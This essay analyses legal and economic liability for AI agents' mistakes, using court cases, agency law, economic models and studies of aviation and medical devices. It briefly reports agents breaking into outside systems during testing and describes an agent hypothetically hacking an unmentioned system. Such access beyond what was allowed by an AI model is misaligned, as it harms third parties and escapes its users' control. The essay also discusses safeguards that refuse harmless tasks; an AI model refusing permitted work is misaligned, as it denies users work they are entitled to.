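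A user who faces a claim may struggle to show what happened. HaystackID notes that records of an agent's actions can be split between the user's device and the provider's servers, and that the provider may delete its part on its own schedule. If the provider isn't a party to the case, the user may need a subpoena to get the logs. The traveller could have the same trouble proving that an agent misread a clear instruction, and a right of recourse against the developer would be of little use without that proof.

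It's also possible that nobody is liable under the CFAA. If an agent running in a user's browser breaks into a system the user never mentioned, then on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the user accessed that system but didn't intend to. The developer didn't intend the break-in either, and it didn't access the system if its servers never connected to it directly. Techdirt discusses a related problem in the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into outside systems during testing: the statute requires intent, and no human had decided to break in. Those companies were running the agents themselves, so they couldn't blame a user, but the intent requirement would still have been an obstacle to holding them liable.

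### Rulings against the company offering the system

Courts have been less receptive when a company denies responsibility for a system it offers to the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a passenger who had used the chatbot on the airline's website after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to give it to him.

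Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had carelessly given false information that the passenger relied on, and it awarded C$650.88 in damages.

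The tribunal treated the AI as a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit did, but ordered the company to pay. The chatbot was Air Canada's tool, placed on its own site to answer on its behalf, whereas the Assistant was a tool that Comet's users sent to another company's store. Air Canada was a deployer, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's developer should reimburse it. As a small-claims decision, the ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

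In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in the federal court in San Francisco, a job applicant sued the software's developer rather than the employers who used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software without getting any of them. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She contrasted this with software that merely applies an employer's criteria. In May 2025 she also let older applicants pursue their age-discrimination claims together. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

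Delegation thus worked against Workday in *Mobley*, because the company looked more like a participant the more of the hiring decision employers handed over. The wording of the statutes partly explains this, since US employment-discrimination law expressly covers an employer's agents, while liability under the CFAA depends on who accessed a computer. There is also a practical difference, since job applicants don't choose Workday and can't adjust its settings. Treating the software as a neutral tool would leave them to sue employers one at a time over the same product.

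In June 2026, a German court held Google responsible for the AI summaries in its search results. People who type a search don't decide what the summary will say, so a court has little basis for attributing it to them. An agent that carries out a user's instructions is a harder case, because a court could cite those instructions as a reason to attribute the agent's actions to the user.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract

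Courts sometimes have to decide what a party knew when a contract was made, even though the contract may have been made by a program with no person involved. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine left its pricing program without market data, and the exchange's software began forcing some customers to buy ether at any available price. B2C2's program had a built-in fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. The trades went through at about that price, and Quoine reversed them the next day.

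B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine replied that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which would have made the contracts void. Because nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program up to the trades. He had included the fallback price in case market data ran short, and the judges accepted that he hadn't meant to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

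This approach would make it even harder for the traveller to escape the Florida booking by claiming mistake, because that claim depends largely on what the hotel knew. If the hotel is taken to know only what the programmer of its booking system knew, perhaps years earlier, it will almost never have known anything about a particular guest. Lord Mance's approach is more generous, but it would not help someone whose booking looked ordinary.

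The majority's rule also fits AI agents badly. B2C2's program always produced the same output from the same inputs, so its author's intentions were a fair guide to what it did. Its programmer also worked for the party that used it, whereas the programmers of a consumer's AI agent work for the developer. A court that followed *Quoine* literally could find that the traveller "knew" whatever the developer's engineers knew, including that the agent tends to confuse cities with the same name. It seems more sensible to use the engineers' knowledge in a negligence claim against the developer.

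### The dispute over agency law

Desai and Riedl argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that agency law already offers answers. They say that lawyers and computer scientists both have to deal with incomplete instructions. Agency law handles this through implied authority, under which an agent may do what the principal (the person it acts for) would reasonably want as part of the task. Computer scientists pursue something similar when they try to align an AI system with its user's aims. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has paid much less attention to loyalty and to the agent's dealings with outsiders, both of which are central to agency law.

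This fits the traveller's case quite well. A human travel agent who saw the flight to Rome would have had no authority to book a hotel in Florida. The hotel could perhaps still enforce the booking if the traveller had made the agent appear authorised, but the traveller could then recover the cost from the agent. Recovering the cost from a software agent would be difficult, because a program has no money.

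Wu uses agency law differently, to replace the Ninth Circuit's test based on data routes. A court would ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, the agent would have the user's permission to enter a site, wherever the agent ran, unless the provider had used the session for its own ends. This is more stable than a rule whose result changes when the same agent moves from a laptop to a data centre. But it tests only for loyalty, and the agent that booked the wrong Naples was carrying out the traveller's task loyally but carelessly.

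One objection is that an AI agent follows the developer's standing instructions, a deployer's settings and the user's request, which can conflict. Wu mentions Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which buys from other retailers for Amazon's customers although Amazon also sells products itself. When human agents have divided loyalties, the law generally requires them to disclose the conflict and get consent. The same rule could apply to AI agents, but the company would have to bear the duty because it knows what the hidden instructions are.

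The more damaging objection is that an AI agent can't pay damages or fear dismissal. A human agent who injures someone is usually personally liable, even if the employer or client is liable too, and might also lose the job. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt argues more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of managing human agents, may work poorly on AI systems that act quickly and make decisions people can't easily interpret. If a court calls the user the principal and the software the agent, all of the legal pressure falls on the user and none on the company that trained the software, which is the arrangement most likely to weaken a developer's incentives.

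Treating the company as the agent avoids this problem. Judge Lin did so in *Mobley*, and Stern and Greenwood suggest something similar for shopping agents. Wu also argues that the provider, not the code, can hold or exceed authority. Wu quotes the US *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Under that wording, either Perplexity or its customer could arguably be the one using the Assistant, since in a sense both were.

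A Stanford paper on the "phantom agent" concerns defendants who blame a system's autonomy for the harm it did. Air Canada's argument, as the tribunal understood it, was a crude example. A developer could argue more subtly that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what its agent would do. That will sometimes be true, but developers decide how much autonomy to give an agent and which actions need approval, so the unpredictability results partly from their own choices. A user can blame the agent's autonomy with more justification, since the user didn't build it. If a court accepted the excuse from both, the guesthouse would receive no compensation.

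### After the rulings

These decisions settle, at most, who may be sued and under which law. The visible responses to the August ruling came mainly from Amazon, which turned to contract claims and blocked another company's agent, and from law firms advising their clients on data routes. Perplexity had no reason in the litigation to say whether it had added or dropped a confirmation screen because of the case, since the dispute was about access and not the Assistant's safety. The Air Canada tribunal ordered a payment but no changes to the chatbot. Suits over injuries linked to chatbots come closer to testing safeguards directly. Proposals to amend the hacking statute could change the *Perplexity* result before developers have fully adjusted to it. A company deciding how much to spend on safeguards also needs to estimate how often it will be sued, what it will pay and how much of that its customers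 will bear.

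## What economic models of liability predict

Economists have modelled how much makers spend on safety since at least the 1970s, mostly with lawnmowers, restaurants and guns in mind. Their models start from the result that, under certain conditions, a product is equally safe whether the law makes the user or the maker pay for the harm it causes. Much of the later work is about what happens when one of those conditions fails, and several of the conditions look doubtful for AI agents.

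### When the liability rule makes no difference

Suppose that over a year of use an agent has a probability *p* of causing a loss of *H* dollars. A safeguard would cost the developer *c* dollars per user and lower the probability to *q*. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of (*p* − *q*)*H* per user, so it is worth building when

(*p* − *q*)*H* > *c*

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 per user and lowers the annual probability of a $10,000 loss from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from $200 to $50 a year, so the $50 safeguard prevents $150 in expected losses. The $10,000 could be the user's own loss or damage to an outsider, such as a guesthouse whose booking site an agent took down in high season.

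A developer that has to pay for the harm builds the safeguard to save $150 in compensation. If the user has to pay instead, the developer loses that incentive, but a user who understands the risk would pay up to $150 more for the safer agent, and a competitor that offered it for $50 more would win the customers. The table shows what each user pays per year on top of the agent's ordinary running cost, assuming competition keeps prices at cost.

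| Who is liable | Agent | Added to the price | User's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Without safeguard | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Developer | With safeguard | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| User | Without safeguard | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| User | With safeguard | $50 | $50 | $100 |

In the table, the safer agent costs the user $100 in total under either rule, and the riskier one costs $200. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, calls this total the "full price" and shows that customers who know each seller's risk will choose the lowest one, which leads sellers to take the right amount of care even if they are never liable. Users in the table also pay for developer liability in advance, through the price.

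Contracts don't change the result if users are well informed. If the law makes the developer liable but an indemnity clause passes the loss back to the user, the user would insist on a lower price and would still pay extra for the safeguard.

When users pay for an agent's mistakes, a developer that leaves out a safeguard avoids the compensation payments but loses the same amount in sales. This is a serious challenge to the worry that user liability weakens developers' incentives to build safeguards.

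Shavell's result depends on some strong assumptions. Sellers compete, courts cost nothing to run and can easily judge whether someone took enough care, and everyone is indifferent between a certain loss of $200 and a 2% chance of losing $10,000. Most users would much prefer the certain loss. That is a reason to make developers insure their users, but whether developers build safeguards is a separate question. It depends more on whether users know the risk and can pay for the harm.

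### Users who cannot see the risk

If users notice only a fifth of the risk, they think the safeguard saves them $30. They won't pay $50 for it, so under user liability the developer doesn't build it. Under developer liability, the developer builds it because it costs $50 and saves the developer $150, regardless of what users believe.

The market can fail even when users judge the average risk correctly. Shavell gives the example of diners who know how often restaurants cause food poisoning but can't tell which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to do so. Similarly, a traveller might know that shopping agents go wrong for about one user in fifty each year but not know which agents have the safeguard. The traveller would expect a loss of $200 from any of them, and wouldn't pay more for an agent because its developer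 claimed it was safer.

This suggests that user liability gives developers more reason to build safeguards that buyers can easily observe. A buyer can see a confirmation screen in a demonstration, but can't easily tell that a developer has trained its model to ask which Naples a customer means. Few travellers would read OpenAI's test results for its 2025 agent, and fewer could use the agent's 91% success rate at asking for confirmation to estimate their expected loss in dollars. A company that runs thousands of tasks through an agent and keeps its own records is much closer to the informed customer in the economic model.

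A guarantee could solve the problem without any change in the law. If a developer promised to cover every $10,000 loss, the promise would cost it $50 a year per user with the safeguard and $200 without. The safer developer could therefore sell a guaranteed agent for less, and customers wouldn't need to understand how it worked. Shavell notes that customers who realise they don't know the risk might insist on such a guarantee, though he leaves guarantees out of his formal model. Clifford Chance's account of technology contracts suggests that business suppliers mostly sell software "as is", without such a guarantee. This may be because customers don't realise how little they know, or because developers fear a guarantee would make their customers careless.

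Developer liability does not fully correct for users' misjudgements because, as Shavell points out, compensation makes customers' beliefs irrelevant only for losses that money can repair. If an agent sends someone's medical history to their employer, a payment may not repair the harm, and a user who underestimated that risk would still have taken too much of it. Rules on payment fraud offer a partial test of the broader prediction, since they often put losses on banks, and customers can't judge how secure those banks are.

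### Users who cannot pay

Now suppose the user understands the risk perfectly but has only $2,000. The guesthouse is owed $10,000 and can collect only a fifth of it. The safeguard removes a 1.5% chance of losing $2,000, so it is worth $30 to the user. The user won't pay $50 for it, so the developer again doesn't build it. Better information would not help, because the user already understands the risk. The guesthouse bears most of the risk and has no say in which agent the user buys.

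Economists call people judgment-proof when they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000. People in this position take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. Shavell finds that under strict liability, those with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

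A negligence rule works somewhat better because users who take reasonable care avoid liability entirely, rather than just reducing their chance of facing it. In the example, suppose a court would regard choosing the safer agent as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the safeguard is worth 1.5% of the user's assets, so only users with more than about $3,300 would pay $50 for it. Under negligence, it removes the whole 2% risk of having to pay, so users with more than $2,500 would buy it, but the user with $2,000 still wouldn't.

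Hay and Spier (2005) note in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* that their results for users with limited wealth are similar for rich users who will probably never be held responsible. With agents, this may be a more common problem than limited wealth. The guesthouse receives a burst of requests from unfamiliar addresses and may never find out who sent them. If it could trace only one user in five, even a millionaire would value the safeguard at $30.

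Developers can be judgment-proof too. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. An agent developer could also cause more harm than it can pay for, because one faulty update can affect all its users at once. If a start-up worth $200 million caused 100,000 losses of $10,000 each, it would owe $1 billion and could pay only a fifth of that. Liability would give this developer much weaker incentives than the basic example suggests.

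People with few assets have little reason to buy insurance against the harm they might cause. Full cover for the user with $2,000 would cost $200 a year at a fair price, but only $40 of that would protect the user's own money. The other $160 would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the guesthouse. Shavell shows that below a certain level of wealth, even risk-averse people rationally buy no cover.

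The law could require users to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how much care people take, but may also keep people with few assets out of useful activities. For agents, insurers could probably check which product a customer uses and whether it has a spending limit, but they would find it much harder to check how carefully the customer writes instructions. If the premium were $200 for the riskier agent and $50 for the safer one, every user would save $150 by choosing the safer agent.

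Hay and Spier argue that compulsory insurance alone would leave manufacturers with too little reason to make safer products. That seems right if every user pays the same premium, but less convincing if insurers set premiums by product, which would require good loss data on agents that change every few months.

### Making the developer pay the rest

Hay and Spier propose "residual-manufacturer liability," under which the user pays first, up to the limit of their assets, and the manufacturer pays the rest. In the example, the user pays $2,000 and the developer pays $8,000. The safeguard saves the developer 1.5% of $8,000, or $120, in expected liability, and saves the user $30. These savings add up to the full $150, so the developer builds the safeguard.

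In the model behind this proposal, many identical manufacturers, all able to pay damages, sell to identical consumers who can see exactly how safe each product is. Both manufacturers and consumers can reduce the risk. Hay and Spier show that making consumers alone liable leads to the best possible outcome if they can pay for all the harm they cause, even when the victims are outsiders. If consumers can't pay for all of it, residual liability is the best of the strict-liability rules. It gives manufacturers the right incentive to invest in safety and raises the price enough to discourage excessive use. Consumers still take too little care because they have only $2,000 to lose.

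Hay and Spier argue that consumers should pay first because they can see a product's features when they buy it, whereas manufacturers can't see or control how carefully people use it. With AI agents, the situation is nearly reversed, because users often can't see the safeguards, while a developer whose servers direct each step can see the instructions and the agent's actions. If this is generally true, there is a case for making the developer pay more than just the damages the user leaves unpaid, at least for users who have no good way to compare agents.

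Residual liability can also backfire when users differ. Hay and Spier give a numerical example with a product that costs $10 to make. Of its users, 99% cause no harm and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% value it at $310.01, but each causes $300 of harm and can't pay for that harm. Without manufacturer liability, the price is $10 and everyone buys. With it, the average cost rises to $13, which is more than the product is worth to the harmless users, so they stop buying. The price then has to rise to $310 to cover the harmful users, who still buy. In this example, residual liability eliminates 99% of sales, all to harmless users, and prevents none of the harm.

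This happens because the seller can't tell the two groups apart and harmless users are more sensitive to price. If the harmful users were the price-sensitive ones, residual liability would do better than user liability. An agent developer usually knows more about its customers than a lawnmower maker does, so it could charge more for an agent with access to payment accounts, or cut off a customer whose agent keeps overloading websites. The example is more worrying for models that people download and run themselves, because the developers can't see how people use them.

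Differences in wealth cause a subtler problem. Under residual liability, the price of an ordinary agent has to cover the harm done by users who can't pay for it. Wealthy users would pay for that harm as well as their own, so developers would try to offer them a cheaper deal without attracting poorer users. Hay and Spier show that competition leads developers to sell wealthy users a separate product with too many safety features. If poor users in the running example had no money at all, the ordinary agent's price would rise by $100, with $50 for the safeguard and $50 for expected compensation. The wealthy users' version would have $100 of safeguards, twice the worthwhile amount, because anything cheaper would attract the poor users too. Whether residual liability is still an improvement depends on how many users can't pay.

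Hay and Spier also leave open how far up the supply chain liability should go. If a gun maker is liable for a shooting, they ask, should the ammunition maker be liable too? Similarly, a guesthouse harmed by an AI agent could sue the agent developer, the model developer and perhaps the company that supplied a search tool. Each extra defendant adds legal costs, which their model ignores. They say manufacturer liability makes practical sense only if users leave enough of the harm unpaid to justify those costs.

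### Careless users, heavy use and needless refusals

In the basic example only the developer can prevent harm, but in practice users can prevent some of it too, for instance by reading a confirmation screen before approving a booking. Suppose this takes $10 worth of the user's time a year and cuts the risk by two-fifths. With the safeguard in place, checking lowers the probability of harm from 0.5% to 0.3%, which saves $20. The cheapest arrangement uses both precautions and costs $90 in total: $50 for the safeguard, $10 for checking and $30 in remaining losses.

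If the developer fully compensates the user for every loss, the user has no financial reason to check, and the total stays at $100. Too much developer liability can therefore weaken the user's incentive to check, much as user liability can weaken the developer's incentive to build safeguards.

Comparative fault is a legal defence that reduces the compensation of someone whose own carelessness contributed to the harm. If a court put half the loss on a user who approved a booking without reading it, skipping the check would cost that user an expected $25 a year. Checking costs $10, so it would be worthwhile at that share, or at any share above a fifth. A careful user would still recover the full loss, so the developer would still have a reason to build the safeguard. Even if users check, the safeguard would cost the developer $50 and save it $90.

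Shavell analysed contributory negligence, an older and harsher version of this defence that leaves a careless victim with nothing. For services and other things people use up as they buy them, he found that only one of the rules he examined, strict liability with this defence, worked well even when customers misjudged the risk.

The effect on developers' incentives depends a lot on what courts count as careless. If clicking past any warning is enough, developers have a reason to show many warnings, since each one helps move losses back to users. The defence would then encourage the repeated prompts that people stop reading. Under a better test, users would be careless only if an ordinary user would have noticed the mistake on that screen. An ordinary user would not have noticed it from the words "Hotel, Naples".

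Liability also affects how much people use agents, which economists call the activity level. Under a negligence rule, a developer that builds the $50 safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes the guesthouse nothing for the remaining $50 of expected harm, so the price leaves out that harm. Someone who values the agent at $80 above its running cost will buy it because the safeguard adds only $50 to the price, although the safeguard and the remaining harm together cost society $100. Shavell compares this to careful drivers who go out on a whim because they don't pay for the accidents that careful driving fails to prevent. Strict liability would add the remaining $50 to the price.

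Even this correction is incomplete when users pay by subscription. Shavell observes that people decide how often to mow after they have paid for a lawnmower. If the maker covers all accidents involving careful owners, those owners have no reason to mow less. A traveller who pays a flat rate for an agent likewise has no reason to limit it to checking 40 hotels instead of 400. Charging by the task would help, because the price of each task could then include its expected harm.

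Shavell argues that under negligence, a company neglects any precaution that courts leave out of their definition of reasonable care, such as research into safety technology. A court can ask whether a developer used a known safeguard, but it would struggle to decide how much the developer should have spent on inventing a better one. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do that research without a court having to judge it. This may be the best argument for holding developers strictly liable for their agents, since many of the safeguards agents need don't work reliably yet.

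Safeguards can also interfere with useful work. If the one in the example makes the agent refuse or question so many harmless tasks that each user loses $120 a year in wasted time, its total cost is $170. That is more than the $150 of harm it prevents, so it isn't worth building. Making the developer liable wouldn't necessarily lead it to build the safeguard anyway, because users notice refusals quickly and would pay $120 less for the agent.

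The risk of excessive safeguards grows if courts award more than the actual harm, and Hay and Spier warn that very large jury awards could discourage useful activity. If awards averaged twice the real loss, the safeguard would save the developer $300, so the developer would add it despite the refusals. User liability tends to lead to too few safeguards when users underestimate the risk, because they see every refusal but only some of the danger.

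### Whether only outsiders should be able to sue

The traveller, unlike the guesthouse, chose the agent and could have picked another. Polinsky and Shavell relied on this difference in their 2010 article on the "uneasy case" for product liability. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), they argued that the law should make firms liable only for harm to third parties, because market prices already make firms account for harm to their own customers.

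Legal costs are an important part of this debate. Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, describes the complaint that product prices include a liability premium much larger than is needed to compensate injured consumers. On that view, the premium works as a tax consumers pay to support an inefficient system.

The running example shows when legal costs should count against developer liability. Suppose each claim costs $8,000 in lawyers and court time, and everyone who suffers a loss makes a claim. With the safeguard in place, 0.5% of users have claims each year, so legal costs average $40 per user a year. If users are well informed, the developer would have built the safeguard anyway and the $40 is wasted. If users see only a fifth of the risk, the developer builds the safeguard only because it is liable. The safeguard is worth $100 per user after paying for itself,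 so liability is still worthwhile at $40 but would not be if a claim cost more than $20,000. For a $600 hotel booking, a lawsuit would almost never be worth its cost, and a cheap refund procedure would help the traveller much more.

Goldberg and Zipursky replied that consumers and third parties are hard to tell apart. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* gives the example of a smoker whose family breathes the smoke at home. Agents would raise many similar cases. The traveller's partner paid half the cost of the Florida room but never chose the agent. An employee doesn't choose the agent that handles the firm's payroll, and a friend doesn't choose the one that reads their private messages in a user's inbox. A court would have to decide which of these people counted as consumers.

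That objection seems strong as a criticism of a sharp legal line, but it barely weakens the economic point. The further someone is from the decision to buy, the less the market protects them. The partner probably had some influence over the choice of agent, while the friend had none. The more serious objection for AI agents is that the market may not protect even buyers, if they can't judge how safe an agent is. Studies of aircraft and medical devices provide some evidence on how large the benefits and legal costs are in practice.

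### Liability between AI companies

Liability also has to be divided among the businesses in the supply chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to deal with customers.

The model developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, after which the agencies choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that each agency's cost per unit of output, with the model in use, is

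*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety training data the model developer pays for, and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is less than one because the developer's general data suits an agency's customers less well than the agency's own data does. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall as the data grows. The costs that more safety training can reduce are *b*, and the costs it can't reduce are *a*.

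At first, only the agencies pay for accidents. The model developer isn't liable and its reputation doesn't suffer, yet it may still invest in safety, because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. The same mechanism made informed users pay for the $50 safeguard, but it works less well here because the developer has to bargain with the agencies and gets only part of what its safety work is worth to them. Tsoy finds that the developer may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Competition, however, generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

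In an appendix, Tsoy considers the case where the model developer is liable too. If the law only splits the existing liability between the developer and the agencies, safety spending and everyone's profits stay the same. The developer raises its fee to cover its share, so the agencies pay more to the developer but less to victims. This is a version of the irrelevance result for businesses. It suggests that the one-way indemnities Stern and Greenwood found in model providers' terms may matter less for safety than they seem to.

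That conclusion depends on an assumption Tsoy changes for this case, so that the developer and each agency bargain over the agency's safety spending as well as the fee. Large companies might negotiate both, but a small agency that accepts a model provider's standard terms online negotiates neither. Tsoy's model also leaves out the possibility that an agency goes bankrupt and can't honour its indemnity.

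Adding new liability, rather than dividing up existing liability, can raise or lower safety spending. In the model, spending depends on the product of two amounts. The first is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, which new liability increases. The second is the margin between the most customers would pay and the costs nobody can avoid, which new liability reduces. If liability raised the first by 20% and cut the second by 2%, their product would rise by about 18%, and the companies would spend more on safety. If it raised the first by 5% and cut the second by 8%, their product would fall by about 3%, and the companies would spend less because they would sell less and have less to gain from improving each sale.

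New liability for preventable accidents should therefore increase safeguards, while liability for accidents that no amount of training could prevent works more like a tax on the product. Excusing the developer for unavoidable mistakes would keep most of the benefit, but a court would have to identify those mistakes. Tsoy limits the model to fairly minor errors that become predictably rarer with more data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

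Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, consider a different set of parties: a user, the company that provides the user's agent, and the platform where the user has an account. They ask who should decide whether the agent may use that account, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Their term "User Control" means that the platform can't block an agent the user has authorised, not that the user pays for harm the agent causes.

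In Zhang and Xu's model, three parties each invest before bargaining over the gains. A platform that can block the agent can demand a large share after the others have invested, so they invest less to begin with. User Control reduces that problem, but Proposition 2 states that it generally still leaves the agent provider with too little incentive to reduce risks to privacy, security and third parties, unless payments between the parties, liability rules or certification provide enough additional incentive.

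The bargaining formula divides the value that the three parties create together, after subtracting expected harm, into equal thirds, and then adjusts for what each pair could achieve without the third party. The agent provider therefore keeps only a third of the benefit when it reduces expected harm. In the running example, the provider would keep $50 of the $150 saving. The safeguard also costs $50, so the provider would gain nothing by building it. If the safeguard cost $60, the provider wouldn't build it, even though it would still save $150. The one-third share comes from how the model splits gains among three parties and is not an estimate of what developers actually keep.

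Proposition 2 is weaker evidence against User Control than it first appears, because the provider keeps the same third under Platform Control. The provider also invests at least as much under User Control as under Platform Control. Since the model assumes a single kind of provider investment that both improves the agent and reduces its risks, it implies that giving users control should make agents no more dangerous, and possibly safer. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that a single variable can't separate performance from safety. A real developer can spend its whole budget on making an agent book hotels faster and nothing on teaching it to check which Naples the user means.

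## Studies of product liability in aviation and medical devices

Economists can test some of these predictions when a new law or court ruling suddenly changes manufacturers' liability. This has happened a few times in the United States to makers of small aircraft and medical devices.

### Aircraft more than 18 years old

American makers of small aircraft could once be sued over any plane they had built, including thousands from the 1930s and 1940s that people still flew. The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* generally bars people on board from suing the maker over an accident that happens more than 18 years after the aircraft was first delivered to a buyer or dealer. The act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not flying a scheduled passenger service. Each replacement part has its own 18-year limit.

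The limit does not block every claim. A maker can still be sued over an accident if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, about the problem that caused it. People who were not on board can also still sue. In the Naples example, this would be like blocking the traveller's claim but allowing the guesthouse's. Polinsky and Shavell later proposed a similar distinction between customers and outsiders, though the act treats passengers as customers even if they had no part in choosing the plane.

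Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for a loss. Two planes of the same model, one built in 1975 and the other in 1980, had much the same design, but in 1995 only the owner of the newer one could sue the maker after a crash.

Because age itself may affect how often planes crash, Helland and Tabarrok measured how the difference in accident rates between planes over and under 18 years old changed after 1994. They adjusted for each plane's age, model, year of manufacture and use. They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal aircraft register and accident records for 1982 to 2003.

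They found that losing the right to sue lowered a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of roughly 0.7% a year. A second comparison, which used only planes that turned 18 after the act had passed, gave almost the same figure. When they reran the analysis as if the act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the act caused the drop. The version published in a journal in 2012 put the drop at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on his economics blog, Marginal Revolution.

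The estimate depends on how the model relates a plane's age to its accident risk. If that relationship is linear, the 2008 figure rises from 11% to 19%. The simplest test, which compares only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, suggests a drop of about 15%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Pilots and owners seem to have become more cautious. They retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. To learn about other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok had to rely on accident reports, which overrepresent careless pilots. So they looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since those could happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In that group, pilots of exempt planes became more likely to have worn seat belts, filed flight plans and had an inspection within the past year. The improvement was mostly in minor accidents, perhaps because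 pilots already had strong reasons to avoid serious ones.

These findings don't show that aircraft makers build safer planes when nobody can sue them. Makers had designed each plane under the old rules, at least 18 years before their liability for it ended. Helland and Tabarrok chose this setting because the care makers took in design was already fixed, so any change in accidents had to come from owners and pilots. Makers could still warn owners about newly discovered faults, but after 1994 they had less reason to. If they did warn less, pilots' extra care prevented more accidents than the estimate suggests.

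The act also gave makers only a weak reason to change how they designed new planes, because they remained liable for each plane's first 18 years. Suppose a plane flies for 40 years, claims are equally likely in each year, and the maker discounts future costs by 5% a year. The maker would then still face about two-thirds of the liability it would have expected without the act.

The act changed the industry. Helland and Tabarrok cite a government report that lawsuits against manufacturers fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, started again. Pilots' associations had lobbied hard for the act, even though their members were giving up the right to sue. They evidently valued reasonably priced new planes more than that right, though their passengers might have preferred to keep it.

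In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) studied the earlier period, when liability was growing. Makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They conclude that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. The link between liability and sales is the weak point in the argument, because a recession in the early 1980s also hurt sales and it is hard to say how much of the 90% was due to liability.

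Customers of AI agents are unlikely to keep using a 20-year-old version, since most developers can switch it off. But if liability made commercial agents expensive, some people might build their own from a downloaded model, much as some people build their own planes. These agents would probably have fewer safeguards and no company watching for problems.

### Medical devices after *Riegel v. Medtronic*

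A balloon catheter burst during a procedure to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. He sued its maker, Medtronic, under New York law for negligent design and labelling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review. The agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each such application, according to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court.

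The Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one, in an opinion by Justice Scalia (2008). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the decision blocks claims for strict liability as well as negligence, but only if they rest on state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. So a patient could presumably still sue a maker that departed from the approved design.

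Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, asked whether device makers took advantage of their new protection. If fear of lawsuits had been holding products back, the ruling should have affected risky ones most. Gentry and McMichael compared approvals in high-risk and low-risk categories before and after the ruling, and found that approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to the low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they treated patients with devices, which fits the idea that some liability had moved from makers to doctors.

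These makers, unlike those in the aircraft study, were deciding what to sell next, so the result applies more directly to developers of AI agents. It suggests that companies consider expected liability when they choose products, but it is weaker evidence that they take less care over safety. Every device in the count had passed FDA review, and a high-risk device may be the only option for some patients. An approval also shows only that a product reached the market, not how carefully its maker designed it.

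Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, come closer to measuring safety. They followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the category concerned. Its competitors also applied less often in that category, though the drop was smaller. Applications in other categories did not fall, the companies kept patenting at the same rate, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended.

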